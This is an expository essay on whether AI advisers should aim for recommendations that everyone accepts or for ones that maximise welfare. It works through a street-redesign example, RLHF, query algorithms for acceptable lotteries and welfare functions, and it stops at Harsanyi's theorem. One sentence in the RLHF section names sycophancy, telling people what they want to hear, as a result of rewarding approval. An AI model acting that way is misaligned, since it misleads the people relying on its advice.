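# Acceptability versus optimality as the target for AI recommendations

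## Two ways to judge a recommendation

An AI system that recommends plans or policies needs a standard for judging its recommendations. Researchers have used two such standards, acceptability and optimality. A recommendation is acceptable if the people concerned would agree to it, and optimal if it scores highest on a measure of their welfare.

The choice of target often makes no difference, because people tend to agree to what is good for them. It matters when a plan brings large gains to some people and a loss that others refuse to accept, or when people misjudge how a plan would affect them. Those who favor acceptability appeal to consent and to the difficulty of measuring welfare. Supporters of optimality reply that people reject plans that would help them and settle for plans that help them very little.

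Both targets have precise formulations. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) starts from AI systems that recommend mortgage and parole decisions, and proposes that these systems maximize a formula for the welfare of everyone affected. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) starts from AI deployments that go ahead only if every party approves, and looks for an option that meets each party's own minimum standard.

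### A street with four plans

Suppose a town wants to redesign its main street and has an AI system assess four plans. The street matters to residents, shopkeepers and the commuters who pass through. The table shows the value of each plan to each group, with the current street in the last row. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. Each row also shows the sum, the product and the smallest of its three values.

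| Plan | Residents | Shopkeepers | Commuters | Sum | Product | Minimum | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrian street | 90 | 80 | 20 | 190 | 144,000 | 20 | Commuters |
| 2. Shared street with bus lane | 60 | 60 | 55 | 175 | 198,000 | 55 | Nobody |
| 3. Wider through road | 40 | 50 | 90 | 180 | 180,000 | 40 | Residents |
| 4. New paving only | 50 | 52 | 50 | 152 | 130,000 | 50 | Nobody |
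| Street left alone | 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 125,000 | 50 | – |

The values are utilities. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, describe a utility function as assigning a number to each possible outcome, with the numbers ranking the outcomes in order of preference. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) treats such a number as a score for an option. The 60 in the residents' column therefore need not measure happiness, and a planner could calculate it from noise, air quality and walking times.

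A stakeholder is a person or group that the decision affects, directly or indirectly, even if they have no say in it. A decision-maker is a stakeholder whose agreement or vote counts. In the street example, all three groups are decision-makers. Families on a parallel road that would take the diverted traffic are also stakeholders, but if the town never asks them, their objections cannot block the decision. Korinek and Balwit make a related distinction between direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, where it also takes account of everyone else it affects. An adviser that satisfies the council by diverting traffic into the next neighborhood would have only direct alignment.

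### What each group will accept

Each decision-maker has an acceptance bar, the lowest value at which they will agree to an option. Choo and colleagues suggest interpreting the bar as the value of what would otherwise happen, such as keeping the current system or adopting a policy that has already been approved. In the street example, every group's bar is 50, the value of leaving the street alone. A group agrees to any plan that meets or exceeds its bar, so the shopkeepers accept the wider road, which is worth exactly 50 to them.

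An option is acceptable if it meets every decision-maker's bar. Plan 1 fails because the commuters would drop from 50 to 20. Plan 3 fails because the residents would drop to 40. That leaves plans 2 and 4.

There may be no plan that every group accepts. Suppose the commuters had been counting on a faster road and set their bar at 80. Only plan 3 would then satisfy them, and the residents would still reject it, so no plan on the list would be acceptable. Choo and colleagues regard a proof that no acceptable plan exists as useful in itself, since the people in charge then know to add new options instead of searching longer for a compromise among the existing ones.

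### What counts as the best plan

Judging options by optimality requires a welfare function, a formula that combines several people's utilities into one score for the group. The option with the highest score is the welfare optimum. The simplest welfare function, which economists call utilitarian, adds the utilities. Plan 1 has the highest total, 190, but the commuters would vote it down. The two plans that everybody would accept total 175 and 152.

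That result depends on the formula. The minimum, which Chen and Hooker trace to the philosopher John Rawls, scores a plan by its worst-off group, and it puts plan 2 first with 55. The product of the utilities also puts plan 2 first. Under the product, doubling any one group's value doubles the score, so raising the commuters from 20 to 40 is worth as much as raising the residents from 90 to 180. Low values therefore weigh heavily. (Chen and Hooker write this function as a sum of logarithms, which ranks options in the same order.)

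The three functions belong to one family, known as alpha fairness:

W = (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + u₃^(1−α)) / (1 − α)

Here u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the three groups' utilities, and α sets how much weight goes to equality. At α = 0 the formula is the plain sum. At α = 1 it would divide by zero, so the sum of logarithms replaces it. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches the one given by the minimum utility. With the street's numbers, plan 1 ranks first for small α, and plan 2 overtakes it just below α = 0.5. Reporting "the optimal plan" therefore means taking a position on how much the commuters' loss should weigh against the residents' gain.

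Some comparisons don't require such a position. One option Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. Plan 2 dominates plan 4, since every group does better with the bus lane than with new paving. Among plans 1, 2 and 3, none dominates another, because switching between any two helps one group and hurts another. Korinek and Balwit use the term "partial ordering" for a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. They argue that in practice social alignment has to work with a partial ordering, because people agree on some comparisons and not on others.

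Plan 4 is a difficult case for acceptability. It meets every threshold, so both it and plan 2 pass a test based only on whether everyone agrees, although no group has any reason to prefer plan 4.

Adding the residents' 90 to the commuters' 20 assumes that a point means the same thing in both columns. Suppose the commuters' values came on a scale twice as long, so that they read 40, 110, 180 and 100, with a bar of 100. The sums become 210, 230, 270 and 202, which makes the wider road the best plan even though nothing about the street has changed. The acceptable plans are still 2 and 4, because each group's values are compared only with that group's own bar. As Choo and colleagues point out, an adviser who requires unanimity doesn't have to compare one person's utility with another's.

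Judging options only as acceptable or unacceptable loses information. Teh (2026) observes in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* that yes-or-no answers don't show how far an option falls short for someone, or how one person's shortfall compares with another's. The commuters miss their bar by 30 points under plan 1 and the residents miss theirs by 10 under plan 3, but an adviser that receives only a "no" from each group can't tell which shortfall is larger.

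### Simon's satisficing

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) is the classic statement of the idea that a chooser may settle for an option that clears a bar instead of looking for the best one. Simon doubted that people facing complex choices do the calculations that economic theory ascribed to them. In his example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He wrote that psychologists would place that boundary at the seller's aspiration level, while economists would place it at the price where selling and not selling are equally attractive. The street example sets its bars the economists' way. One objection is that a rational seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, though both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers may come one at a time, and the seller may have to answer each before seeing the next. Settling for a good option can also save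 a lot of effort. In two chess positions that Simon worked through, looking for a good move instead of the best one cut the possible lines of play from roughly 10²⁴ to fewer than 100.

Choosing an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best is now called satisficing. Simon applied it to groups as well. Each member has a separate payoff and minimum, and an outcome is satisfactory when every payoff reaches its minimum, as in plans 2 and 4. He made clear that there may be no satisfactory option, or several. He also expected the minimums to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are not. Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit Simon's paper with the first formal account of choice by an economic agent with limited knowledge and computing power.

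### Training on human judgments

An AI adviser rarely receives a table of utilities, but its developers can collect people's opinions of its output. The standard way to train on these opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the one they preferred. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task that is hard to write a scoring rule for by hand.

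In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The contractors preferred the output of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

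The usual formula for the reward model, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The last stage of training then maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for departing from the model's earlier behavior. Without the penalty, the model may drift toward answers that the reward model scores too highly.

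RLHF does not fit neatly under either target. It learns from people's approval, which sounds like acceptability, but it trains the model to maximize predicted approval, with no threshold for acceptability. The data cannot show where such a threshold lies, because adding ten points to every score would leave all the predicted preferences unchanged. A resident who prefers plan 4 to plan 3, for example, might find both acceptable or neither. High predicted approval is also not the same as high welfare, and one known result of rewarding it is sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear at the expense of truth or sound advice.

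Whether a recommendation is acceptable also depends on who judges it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to the preferences of their contractors and to their own, since they wrote the labeling instructions. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers did not present either group as the right source of preferences for everyone the model might affect.

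A later variant, direct preference optimization, which Liu and colleagues also cover, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Some developers now also train on other kinds of material. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that chat-based RLHF made up the vast majority of the company's alignment training when it built its Claude 4 models. The company's later training also uses documents about a written constitution for the model and examples that explain why one action is better than another.

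### Three senses of "acceptable"

Calling a plan acceptable can mean that people accept it now, that they would accept it after reflection, or that someone could justify it to each of them.

Current acceptance is the easiest to observe, because it only requires asking people. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, warns that policymakers who consider only acceptance can miss ethical problems, especially where risks cross borders or generations. His test case is a nuclear waste repository shared by several countries, where the people who will live beside it in five hundred years cannot vote on it today. He would keep the polling, because ethical analysis alone usually leaves out what stakeholders think. He proposes combining the two through Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and particular judgments against each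 other until they fit.

Acceptance after reflection replaces the actual answer with the one people would give if they were better informed. Korinek and Balwit quote a well-known version from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote of "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Residents might vote for a wider road because nobody has told them about the noise, but they might well not accept it on reflection. This standard is difficult to apply because somebody has to work out what better-informed residents would say, and the actual residents cannot simply confirm it.

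Whether a recommendation is justifiable to each person depends more on reasons than on votes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll et al., 2024) argues that adding up people's stated preferences may fail to track either their welfare or what is morally acceptable. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that all the relevant stakeholders have negotiated and agreed on. This approach belongs to the contractualist tradition, which looks for principles that people could justify to one another. A shopkeeper who opposes the bus lane only because it would bring customers to a rival across the road does not accept it in the ordinary sense, but would struggle to defend the veto to the other groups. The bars of 50 in the street example record only what each group would say today, whether or not it could justify its position to the others.

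## How acceptance is defined and how an acceptable option is found

Without a table like the one for the street, an adviser has to find out what each group would accept. Teh notes that customers may not want to share their test data, and a safety team may find its threshold hard to put into words. But people can still say whether they would accept a concrete proposal. Choo and colleagues work out how an adviser can use only these yes-or-no answers to find an option that everyone accepts, or establish that there is none.

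### Acceptance as a set of constraints

In their model, n decision-makers face m options. Each decision-maker has a utility for every option and an acceptance bar, all on a scale from 0 to 1. (Dividing the street's numbers by 100 puts them on this scale.) The adviser sees none of these numbers. It may propose a single option or a lottery, which picks one option at random with stated probabilities. The value of a lottery to a decision-maker is its expected utility, the average of the options' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Someone with utilities u₁, …, uₘ and bar τ accepts the lottery with probabilities x₁, …, xₘ exactly when

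x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + … + xₘuₘ ≥ τ

The adviser has nothing to maximize. It needs probabilities that satisfy one such inequality for each decision-maker, and any that do so will serve.

Lotteries matter because a mix of options can be acceptable even when no single option is. Teh gives an example with two versions of a chatbot. The cautious version gives a harmful reply to 0.1% of risky prompts and refuses 15% of harmless requests. The permissive version gives a harmful reply to 0.9% of risky prompts and refuses 3% of harmless requests. A safety team allows at most 0.5% harmful replies and a customer allows at most 10% refusals, so the cautious version refuses too often and the permissive version gives too many harmful replies. If the developer sends 55% of conversations to the cautious version and the rest to the permissive one, the overall rates are 0.46% harmful replies and 9.6% refusals, which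 are within both limits.

A lottery can also produce an acceptable option in the street example. The commuters reject plan 1, the pedestrian street, and the residents reject plan 3, the wider road. If the town draws lots between these two and plan 1 wins with probability p, the residents can expect 90p + 40(1 − p), which is at least 50 when p is at least 1/5. The commuters can expect 20p + 90(1 − p), which is at least 50 when p is at most 4/7. The shopkeepers accept both plans, so they accept any lottery between them.

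| Chance of plan 1 (otherwise plan 3) | Residents | Shopkeepers | Commuters | Sum | Rejected by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 180 | Residents |
| 1/5 | 50 | 56 | 76 | 182 | Nobody |
| 1/2 | 65 | 65 | 55 | 185 | Nobody |
| 4/7 | 68.6 | 67.1 | 50 | 185.7 | Nobody |
| 1 | 90 | 80 | 20 | 190 | Commuters |

In expectation, the even draw Pareto-dominates plan 2, the shared street, which is worth 60, 60 and 55 to the three groups. At p = 4/7 the expected sum is 185.7, compared with 175 for plan 2. Any lottery over the four plans with a higher expected sum would leave some group below its bar.

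With three options, every lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the options themselves. The lotteries that a group values at exactly its bar lie on a straight line, because expected utility changes at a constant rate as probability moves from one option to another. The group accepts every lottery on one side of that line. With more options, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and the accepted side is called a half-space. A lottery is acceptable to everyone if it lies in every group's half-space. Once the adviser knows the half-spaces, linear programming, a standard and fast technique, will find such a lottery or show that none exists.

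Unanimity still needs no comparison between people, because each inequality contains only one person's utilities. With single plans, it only matters whether each value is above or below the bar, but with lotteries the gaps between a person's values matter too. The commuters' values of 20, 55 and 90, for example, imply that they like the shared street exactly as much as an even draw between plans 1 and 3. Choo and colleagues take this treatment of utilities from the expected-utility theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, which derives such numbers from consistent preferences over gambles.

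### Learning one person's constraint

To learn a decision-maker's half-space, the adviser first asks about each option on its own. A decision-maker who accepts or rejects every option will do the same with every lottery over them. Otherwise, the adviser combines a rejected option and an accepted one in a lottery, and looks for the smallest chance of the accepted option at which the decision-maker accepts the lottery. Choo and colleagues call this the turning point.

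The adviser finds the turning point by bisection, which halves the range of possibilities with each question. The commuters, for example, reject plan 1 and accept plan 3. An even draw between the two plans is worth 55 to them, so they say yes. With a 1/4 chance of plan 3, the draw is worth 37.5, and they say no. They also say no at 3/8 (46.25) and yes at 7/16 (50.6). These four answers place the turning point, which is exactly 3/7, between 3/8 and 7/16.

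Bisection alone only narrows the range. To get an exact answer, Choo and colleagues assume that all utilities and bars are multiples of a small step ε, which is 0.01 for the street. Every turning point is then a fraction whose denominator is at most 1/ε, here 100, and any two different fractions of this kind are at least ε² apart. Once the range is narrower than ε²/2, it contains only one such fraction. For the street, this takes 15 questions. Some such assumption is unavoidable because two people's bars may leave exactly one acceptable lottery, and no finite series of yes-or-no answers can identify an arbitrary real number.

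It takes m − 1 turning points to fix a half-space. The commuters' other two are a 6/7 chance of plan 2 and a certainty of plan 4, which only just meets their bar. The reciprocals of the three turning points give the commuters' constraint:

(7/6)x₂ + (7/3)x₃ + x₄ ≥ 1

The commuters would accept a lottery exactly when it satisfies this inequality, so the adviser has learned what they will agree to without learning any of their utilities.

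### Learning only from those who object

An adviser could learn everyone's half-space in this way and then look for an overlap. Each answer may cost an evaluation run or a human review, however, so Choo and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns a person's constraint only after that person has rejected something:

1. Among the lotteries that satisfy all the constraints learned so far, propose the one that gives the first option on the list the highest probability, using the second option to break ties, and so on.
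2. Ask the decision-makers whose constraints are still unknown. If they all accept, return the lottery.
3. At the first rejection, learn that person's half-space and go back to step 1.
4. If no lottery satisfies the learned constraints, or if someone rejects every option, report that there is no acceptable lottery.

In the street example, the adviser starts with no constraints and so proposes plan 1. The residents and shopkeepers accept, but the commuters don't. The adviser learns the commuters' inequality and then proposes plan 1 with probability 4/7, the largest the inequality allows, and plan 3 with probability 3/7. The residents and shopkeepers accept this too, so the search ends after 54 questions. Learning all three groups' constraints would have taken 102.

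The result depends on the order of the list. If plan 2 had come first, everyone would have accepted it and the adviser would have stopped after three questions. The adviser would also have stopped after three questions if plan 4, the new paving, had come first, even though every group would do better with plan 2. The order also explains why the commuters end up at exactly 50, since the adviser pushes plan 1 as far as they will tolerate. Commuters who foresaw this might overstate their bar. Choo and colleagues set such strategic answers aside, but the section on combining judgments discusses them.

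The table gives the number of questions in terms of n, m and ε. O(…) means that the number grows no faster than the expression in brackets, up to a constant factor, and Ω(…) means that it grows at least that fast.

| Task | Questions |
|---|---|
| Learn one person's half-space | O(m log(1/ε)) |
| Learn everyone's half-space | O(nm log(1/ε)) |
| Learn only from those who object | O(n² + nm log(1/ε)) at worst |
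| Learn from random samples | O(nm log n + min{n, m³ log n} · m log(1/ε)) on average |
| Lower bound for any method that is always right | Ω((n − min{n, m}) + (min{n, m} − 1) log(1/ε)) |

The n² arises because the adviser has to ask about each new proposal with everyone whose constraint it hasn't learned. Learning only from objectors therefore saves no questions in the worst case, but it does when few people object. A good guess about who will object saves more. If the adviser asks the likely objectors first and has to learn only R constraints, O((n + m log(1/ε))R) questions are enough. A bad guess doesn't change the worst-case bound.

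Random sampling works well when there are few options and very many people. In each round, the adviser learns the half-spaces of a small sample, finds a lottery that everyone in the sample accepts, and proposes it to everyone. People who reject it become twice as likely to enter the next sample. This works because some group of at most m people always determines the outcome, and at least one of them rejects each failed proposal. With four options and a million decision-makers, the constants in the proof imply that the adviser learns fewer than 20,000 half-spaces on average, though it still has to ask all million people about each proposal.

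A method that is always right must ask everyone before declaring a lottery acceptable, because anyone it hasn't asked might reject every lottery. The logarithm in the lower bound comes from cases Choo and colleagues construct, in which only one of many lotteries is acceptable and each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates.

### When nothing is acceptable

In the first section, the commuters set their bar at 80, which left no acceptable plan. A lottery that gives plan 1 a 1/5 chance and plan 3 a 4/5 chance is worth 50 to the residents and 76 to the commuters, and no plan or lottery that the residents accept is worth more to the commuters. Allowing lotteries therefore raises the highest bar the commuters could have set and still had met from 55 to 76, which is still short of 80.

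A short calculation proves that 80 is too high. Multiplying the residents' value by 7 and the commuters' by 5, then adding the results, gives 730 for plans 1 and 3 and less for plans 2 and 4, so no lottery can exceed 730. Meeting both bars would require at least 7 × 50 + 5 × 80 = 750. The weights 7 and 5 serve only to expose the contradiction and don't imply that one group's interests count for more.

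Choo and colleagues show that when the algorithm reports failure, it can also name, without asking further questions, a group of at most m people whose demands already conflict. This follows from Helly's theorem, a result about when convex shapes have a point in common. In the street example, the conflict is between the residents and the commuters and does not involve the shopkeepers. The town therefore learns whose demands a new plan would have to reconcile.

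If the town has to decide anyway, it might look for the lottery that the most people accept. Choo and colleagues prove that finding this lottery is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Their proof starts from another hard problem, finding k people in a network who all know one another. They create one option for each person in the network, then add three kinds of decision-makers. Some object if any option gets a probability above 1/k. Others each want one particular option to get at least 1/k, and others want two acquaintances' options to get 2/k between them. If a group of k mutual acquaintances exists, the lottery with the most supporters spreads its probability evenly over them, so finding that lottery would solve the network problem. Unanimity requires every constraint to hold, whereas here the adviser also has to work out which ones to give up.

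The difficulty comes from long lists of options. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* gives an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of options, so the difficulty is small for a town with four plans. It also covers cases where the adviser can't ask everyone. If a developer always consults the same internal teams and large customers, then in the worst case nothing is guaranteed for anyone else, however many questions those few answer. A random sample does give a guarantee, and the sample size needed doesn't grow with the population. In simulations with 500 decision-makers, a lottery based on a random sample of 120 averaged fewer than 10 more rejections than the best possible lottery.

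Counting rejections ignores how far an option misses each person's limit. Suppose a regulator in the chatbot example caps harmful replies at 0.3%. At least 75% of conversations must then go to the cautious version, but the customer's limit allows only about 58%. Only the customer objects whether the developer sends 75% or 100% there, but the refusal rate is two points over the limit at 75% and five points over at 100%. Teh therefore minimizes the size of the misses. Since yes-or-no answers don't reveal raw shortfalls, Teh measures the distance between the chosen lottery and the edge of each person's half-space, then combines these distances into an average that can give extra weight to the largest. This problem is easy to solve once the adviser knows the half-spaces. However, the method counts equal distances as equally serious for everyone, which reintroduces a comparison between people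 when no option is acceptable to all of them.

### Would anyone accept a lottery over a street?

The model is exact for the chatbot, because harmful replies and refusals average out over many conversations. But the town builds only one street, so the lottery with p = 4/7 is certain to leave one group below its bar. That group is the commuters if plan 1 wins and the residents if plan 3 wins. Plan 2 leaves no group below its bar. The group that loses the lottery agreed to it, but would reject the result if the town asked again the next day.

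The model can account for part of this worry. Utilities can reflect a dislike of risk or even a complete refusal to gamble. Commuters who won't tolerate any chance of plan 1 behave as if that plan had utility 0, the other plans had utility 1 and their bar were 1. If the residents likewise refuse any chance of plan 3, the only acceptable lotteries are plans 2 and 4 and mixtures of the two, so drawing lots gains the town nothing. According to *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, the model leaves out acceptance that depends on the spread of outcomes, on uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, or on a tendency to overweight or underweight some probabilities.

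Bisection also relies on exact answers, which Teh calls an idealized baseline for human reviewers. Reviewers may be unsure near their own boundary, where most of the questions fall. If errors are random and independent, the adviser can repeat each question and take the majority answer. But a commuter who remembers the last answer will probably repeat it, even if it was wrong. The experiments in the two follow-up papers are computer simulations, so they can't show how people would respond to a real draw.

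A town might do better to treat the probabilities as shares of time, since a lottery has the same mathematical form as a division of time or money among options. A 4/7 chance of plan 1 would then mean closing the street to cars four days a week and opening it for the other three. The calculations still hold only if each group's benefit is proportional to the number of days. Plan 3 is also hard to include in such a schedule, because the town can't widen a road for only some days of the week.

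### When the procedure matters as well

Some people who object to a lottery may accept either plan but dislike deciding by lot. In Choo and colleagues' model, they can only reject the lottery, and the adviser will attribute their objection to the plans. Abramowitz and Mattei (2022), in *Social Mechanism Design*, make the procedure part of what people accept or reject. They define a decision as the votes, the rule the group applies to them, and the outcome.

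They distinguish several types of people, using the example of friends choosing a restaurant. A consequentialist cares only about which restaurant the group goes to, and a proceduralist only about how the group chooses it. A conjunctivist insists on both an acceptable rule and an acceptable outcome, whereas a disjunctivist is content with either. In the bus lane example, a resident who would accept the bus lane only after a majority vote is a conjunctivist. A shopkeeper who would be happy with the bus lane however it was chosen, and with anything else that won a majority, is a disjunctivist.

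People also differ in whether they care which rule the group used. Suppose the council chooses the bus lane on its own authority, but it would have won a majority of the votes anyway. Some supporters of majority rule, whom Abramowitz and Mattei call implementation-indifferent, will be satisfied because their rule would have produced the same result. Others will still object that the council ignored the vote.

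The aim is now to find the decision that the most people accept. For each possible outcome, the method considers the permitted rules that would produce it from the actual votes, and picks the one that gains the support of the most people who don't already accept the outcome. It then chooses the outcome with the most total support. The method works for a mixture of types because, once the votes are known, it can replace each person with a disjunctivist who accepts exactly the same feasible decisions.

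How much acceptance this guarantees depends heavily on the type. Abramowitz and Mattei work out the worst case for a choice between a proposal and the status quo, where the permitted rules are simple majority and supermajority thresholds. If everyone is a disjunctivist with at least one acceptable outcome, at least half will accept the decision. If everyone is a conjunctivist who cares which rule was used, the guarantee can drop to two people out of n, even though each person would accept at least one feasible decision. This is because there are only about n/2 thresholds, so if each person accepts only one, at least two people must share a threshold, but possibly no more than two share any one of them.

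Votes on the voting rule itself turn out much better. Suppose a ten-member council decides by simple majority and considers raising the threshold to 70%. Seven members want a threshold of 70% or higher, and three want a lower one. Assume that, of two thresholds on the same side of their ideal, members prefer the closer one, and that they accept a decision if they get what they voted for or if their own ideal rule would have given the same result. The seven vote for the change and it passes. The other three accept it because seven votes out of ten would also have been enough under their ideal thresholds. Abramowitz and Mattei prove that everyone always accepts the change when the new threshold is the highest t for which at least a share t of the members want a threshold of t or higher.

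The theorem assumes that someone knows which rules and outcomes each person would accept, and Abramowitz and Mattei regard finding this out as an open problem. People can't gain by misreporting which decisions they accept, but they may gain by voting insincerely. The model also leaves out people's attitudes to randomization, so the town can't use it to predict how the residents and commuters would feel about a random draw.

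## Where acceptance and welfare part, and which should give way

Acceptance bars sort the options into two groups, acceptable and unacceptable, while a welfare function puts all the options in order. Let uᵢ(x) be the value of option x to decision-maker i, and let τᵢ be that person's bar. The set of acceptable options is

A = {x : uᵢ(x) ≥ τᵢ for every decision-maker i}

The welfare optimum is the option x with the highest score W(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x)), and it may lie inside or outside A. If W is the sum, the optimum for the street is plan 1, the pedestrian street, which lies outside A because it fails the commuters' bar. Plan 2, the shared street, and plan 4, the new paving, both lie inside A, and we can't rank them by the bars alone.

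### The best acceptable plan and its price

An adviser can combine the two targets by choosing the option in A with the highest welfare score. Chen and Hooker's approach allows this because it maximizes a welfare function subject to constraints, such as a bank's budget or the total risk it will tolerate. Each decision-maker's bar adds one more constraint. For the street, the result is plan 2.

This hybrid also rules out choices like the new paving. Any option that Pareto-dominated the hybrid's choice would also meet every bar, since nobody would do worse, and it would have a higher score. The argument works for any welfare function that rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses. The minimum doesn't always rise then, so an adviser that maximizes the minimum needs a tie-breaking rule.

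Respecting the bars lowers the best total score from 190 (plan 1) to 175 (plan 2), a loss of 15 points, or about 8%. If the town measures welfare by the product or the minimum instead of the sum, it loses nothing, because plan 2 already ranks first. Allowing lotteries would reduce the loss under the sum to about 4 points.

The welfare lost by requiring acceptance also depends on which plans are on the list. Without plan 2, the best acceptable plan would be new paving, and the loss would rise to 38 points. The loss can also depend on a single group. The residents and shopkeepers accept plan 1, which would give the town 190 points, so only the commuters' bar rules it out. If the commuters raised that bar from 50 to 56, they would reject plan 2 as well, and no plan would be acceptable.

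### When payments close the gap

So far, each group has received only what a plan gives it. But the town might be able to move value between groups, for instance by charging shops a levy to fund cheaper bus fares. A payment worth 30 points would bring the commuters from 20 to 50, and they would then accept plan 1. The residents and shopkeepers are 40 and 30 points above their bars under that plan, so together they could fund the payment and have 40 points left over.

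If groups can transfer value to one another without loss, payments can make a plan acceptable exactly when its total is at least the sum of the bars, here 150. So if any plan can win everyone's agreement, the plan with the highest total can too. Payments can even make plan 1 better for everyone than plan 2, the shared street. If the residents pay 20 points and the shopkeepers pay 16, the three groups end up with 70, 64 and 56, compared with 60, 60 and 55 under plan 2.

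Real transfers lose some of their value, either to administration or because the recipients value a bus pass at less than it cost. Let k be the share of each point that reaches the commuters. Giving them 30 points then takes 30/k from the others, which they will still accept if k is at least 3/7, or 43%. But the total after the payment is 220 − 30/k, which is below plan 2's 175 if k is less than 2/3, or 67%. So if k is between 43% and 67%, plan 1 with payments is acceptable but produces less welfare than the shared street.

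The payment also has to be made. Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Plan 1 passes that test while leaving the commuters at 20. Korinek and Balwit count an effect on other people as an externality if those people have neither agreed to it nor received compensation for it, so hypothetical compensation isn't enough. An AI system's operator may ignore such side effects.

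Promising people compensation gives them a reason to exaggerate what they need. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies how two parties might bargain over a machine that acts for both of them, and notes that either may exaggerate how well it would do without a deal. Commuters who claimed a bar of 80 could ask for 60 points instead of 30, and the other groups would still have enough to give them.

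### Letting people influence the objective

The calculations so far assume that each group cares only about its own column of the table, but people may also care how a plan treats others. In *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation* (FAccT 2024), Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe let participants say how much inequality bothers them and build the answers into what the system maximizes.

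In their main model, n people share several divisible goods. The standard approach maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. The participatory approach maximizes the sum of adjusted values, using a formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ · Bᵢ − βᵢ · Fᵢ

Bᵢ measures how far person i is behind the others by adding up the gaps to everyone better off and dividing by n − 1. Fᵢ does the same for everyone worse off. The weights αᵢ and βᵢ measure how much person i dislikes being behind and being ahead. Shirali and colleagues assume that both weights are below 1/2 and that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

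The formula still works on the street's numbers, even though the street isn't a set of divisible goods. The table uses α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 for all three groups. The inequality column gives the sum of the three B terms, which equals the sum of the three F terms.

| Plan | Sum of utilities | Inequality | Sum of adjusted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pedestrian street | 190 | 70 | 169 |
| 2. Shared street with bus lane | 175 | 5 | 173.5 |
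| 3. Wider through road | 180 | 50 | 165 |
| 4. New paving only | 152 | 2 | 151.4 |

The chosen plan changes from plan 1 to plan 2. Shirali and colleagues define the loss from such a change as the fall in the ordinary sum, which is 15 points here. The gain is the rise in the adjusted sum, which is 4.5 points.

They then work out how large the loss can get. With two people, the participatory approach transfers a good from the better-off person to the other only if the other values it nearly as much. At the weights above, "nearly" means at least 54% as much, so at most 46% of the good's value is lost. In general the largest share that can be lost is

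c = 2(β₁ + α₂) / (1 + β₁ + α₂)

where person 1 is the better-off one. For small weights, c grows roughly in line with people's dislike of inequality. A similar bound holds for any number of people, and the relative loss does not grow with the size of the group. Shirali and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result on strict fairness requirements, such as the rule that nobody may prefer another person's share to their own. There, the ratio of the best possible total to the best fair total grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of people. If people's valuations are independent and well spread out, the expected loss is smaller still, growing with the square of their dislike of inequality.

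The gain in the adjusted sum can be far larger than the loss in the ordinary sum. Take two goods that Ann values at 100 each, while Ben values one at 99 and the other at 50. Maximizing the ordinary sum gives Ann both goods, for utilities of 200 and 0. With the same α and β as before, the participatory approach gives Ben the good he values at 99. The ordinary sum falls from 200 to 199, while the adjusted sum rises from 140 to 198.7. Shirali and colleagues prove that the ratio of gain to loss has no upper limit.

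Ann, however, loses half of what she had. In the worst case, one person's utility can fall by a factor close to n, the number of people. Shirali and colleagues suggest that the fault often lies with the standard allocation, which gave one person nearly everything. That is a fair point about Ann, but the model contains no bars or vetoes, so participants like her can influence the formula and still receive an outcome they would reject. If the street's groups cared less about inequality, with α and β totaling less than about 0.23, the participatory approach would still choose plan 1 and leave the commuters at 20.

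### Harsanyi's argument for adding utilities

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who go on to criticize its use in AI, set out the theorem as follows. Assume that each person's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory, and that the AI system's do too. Assume also that whenever everyone prefers one option or gamble to another, so does the AI. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

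U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

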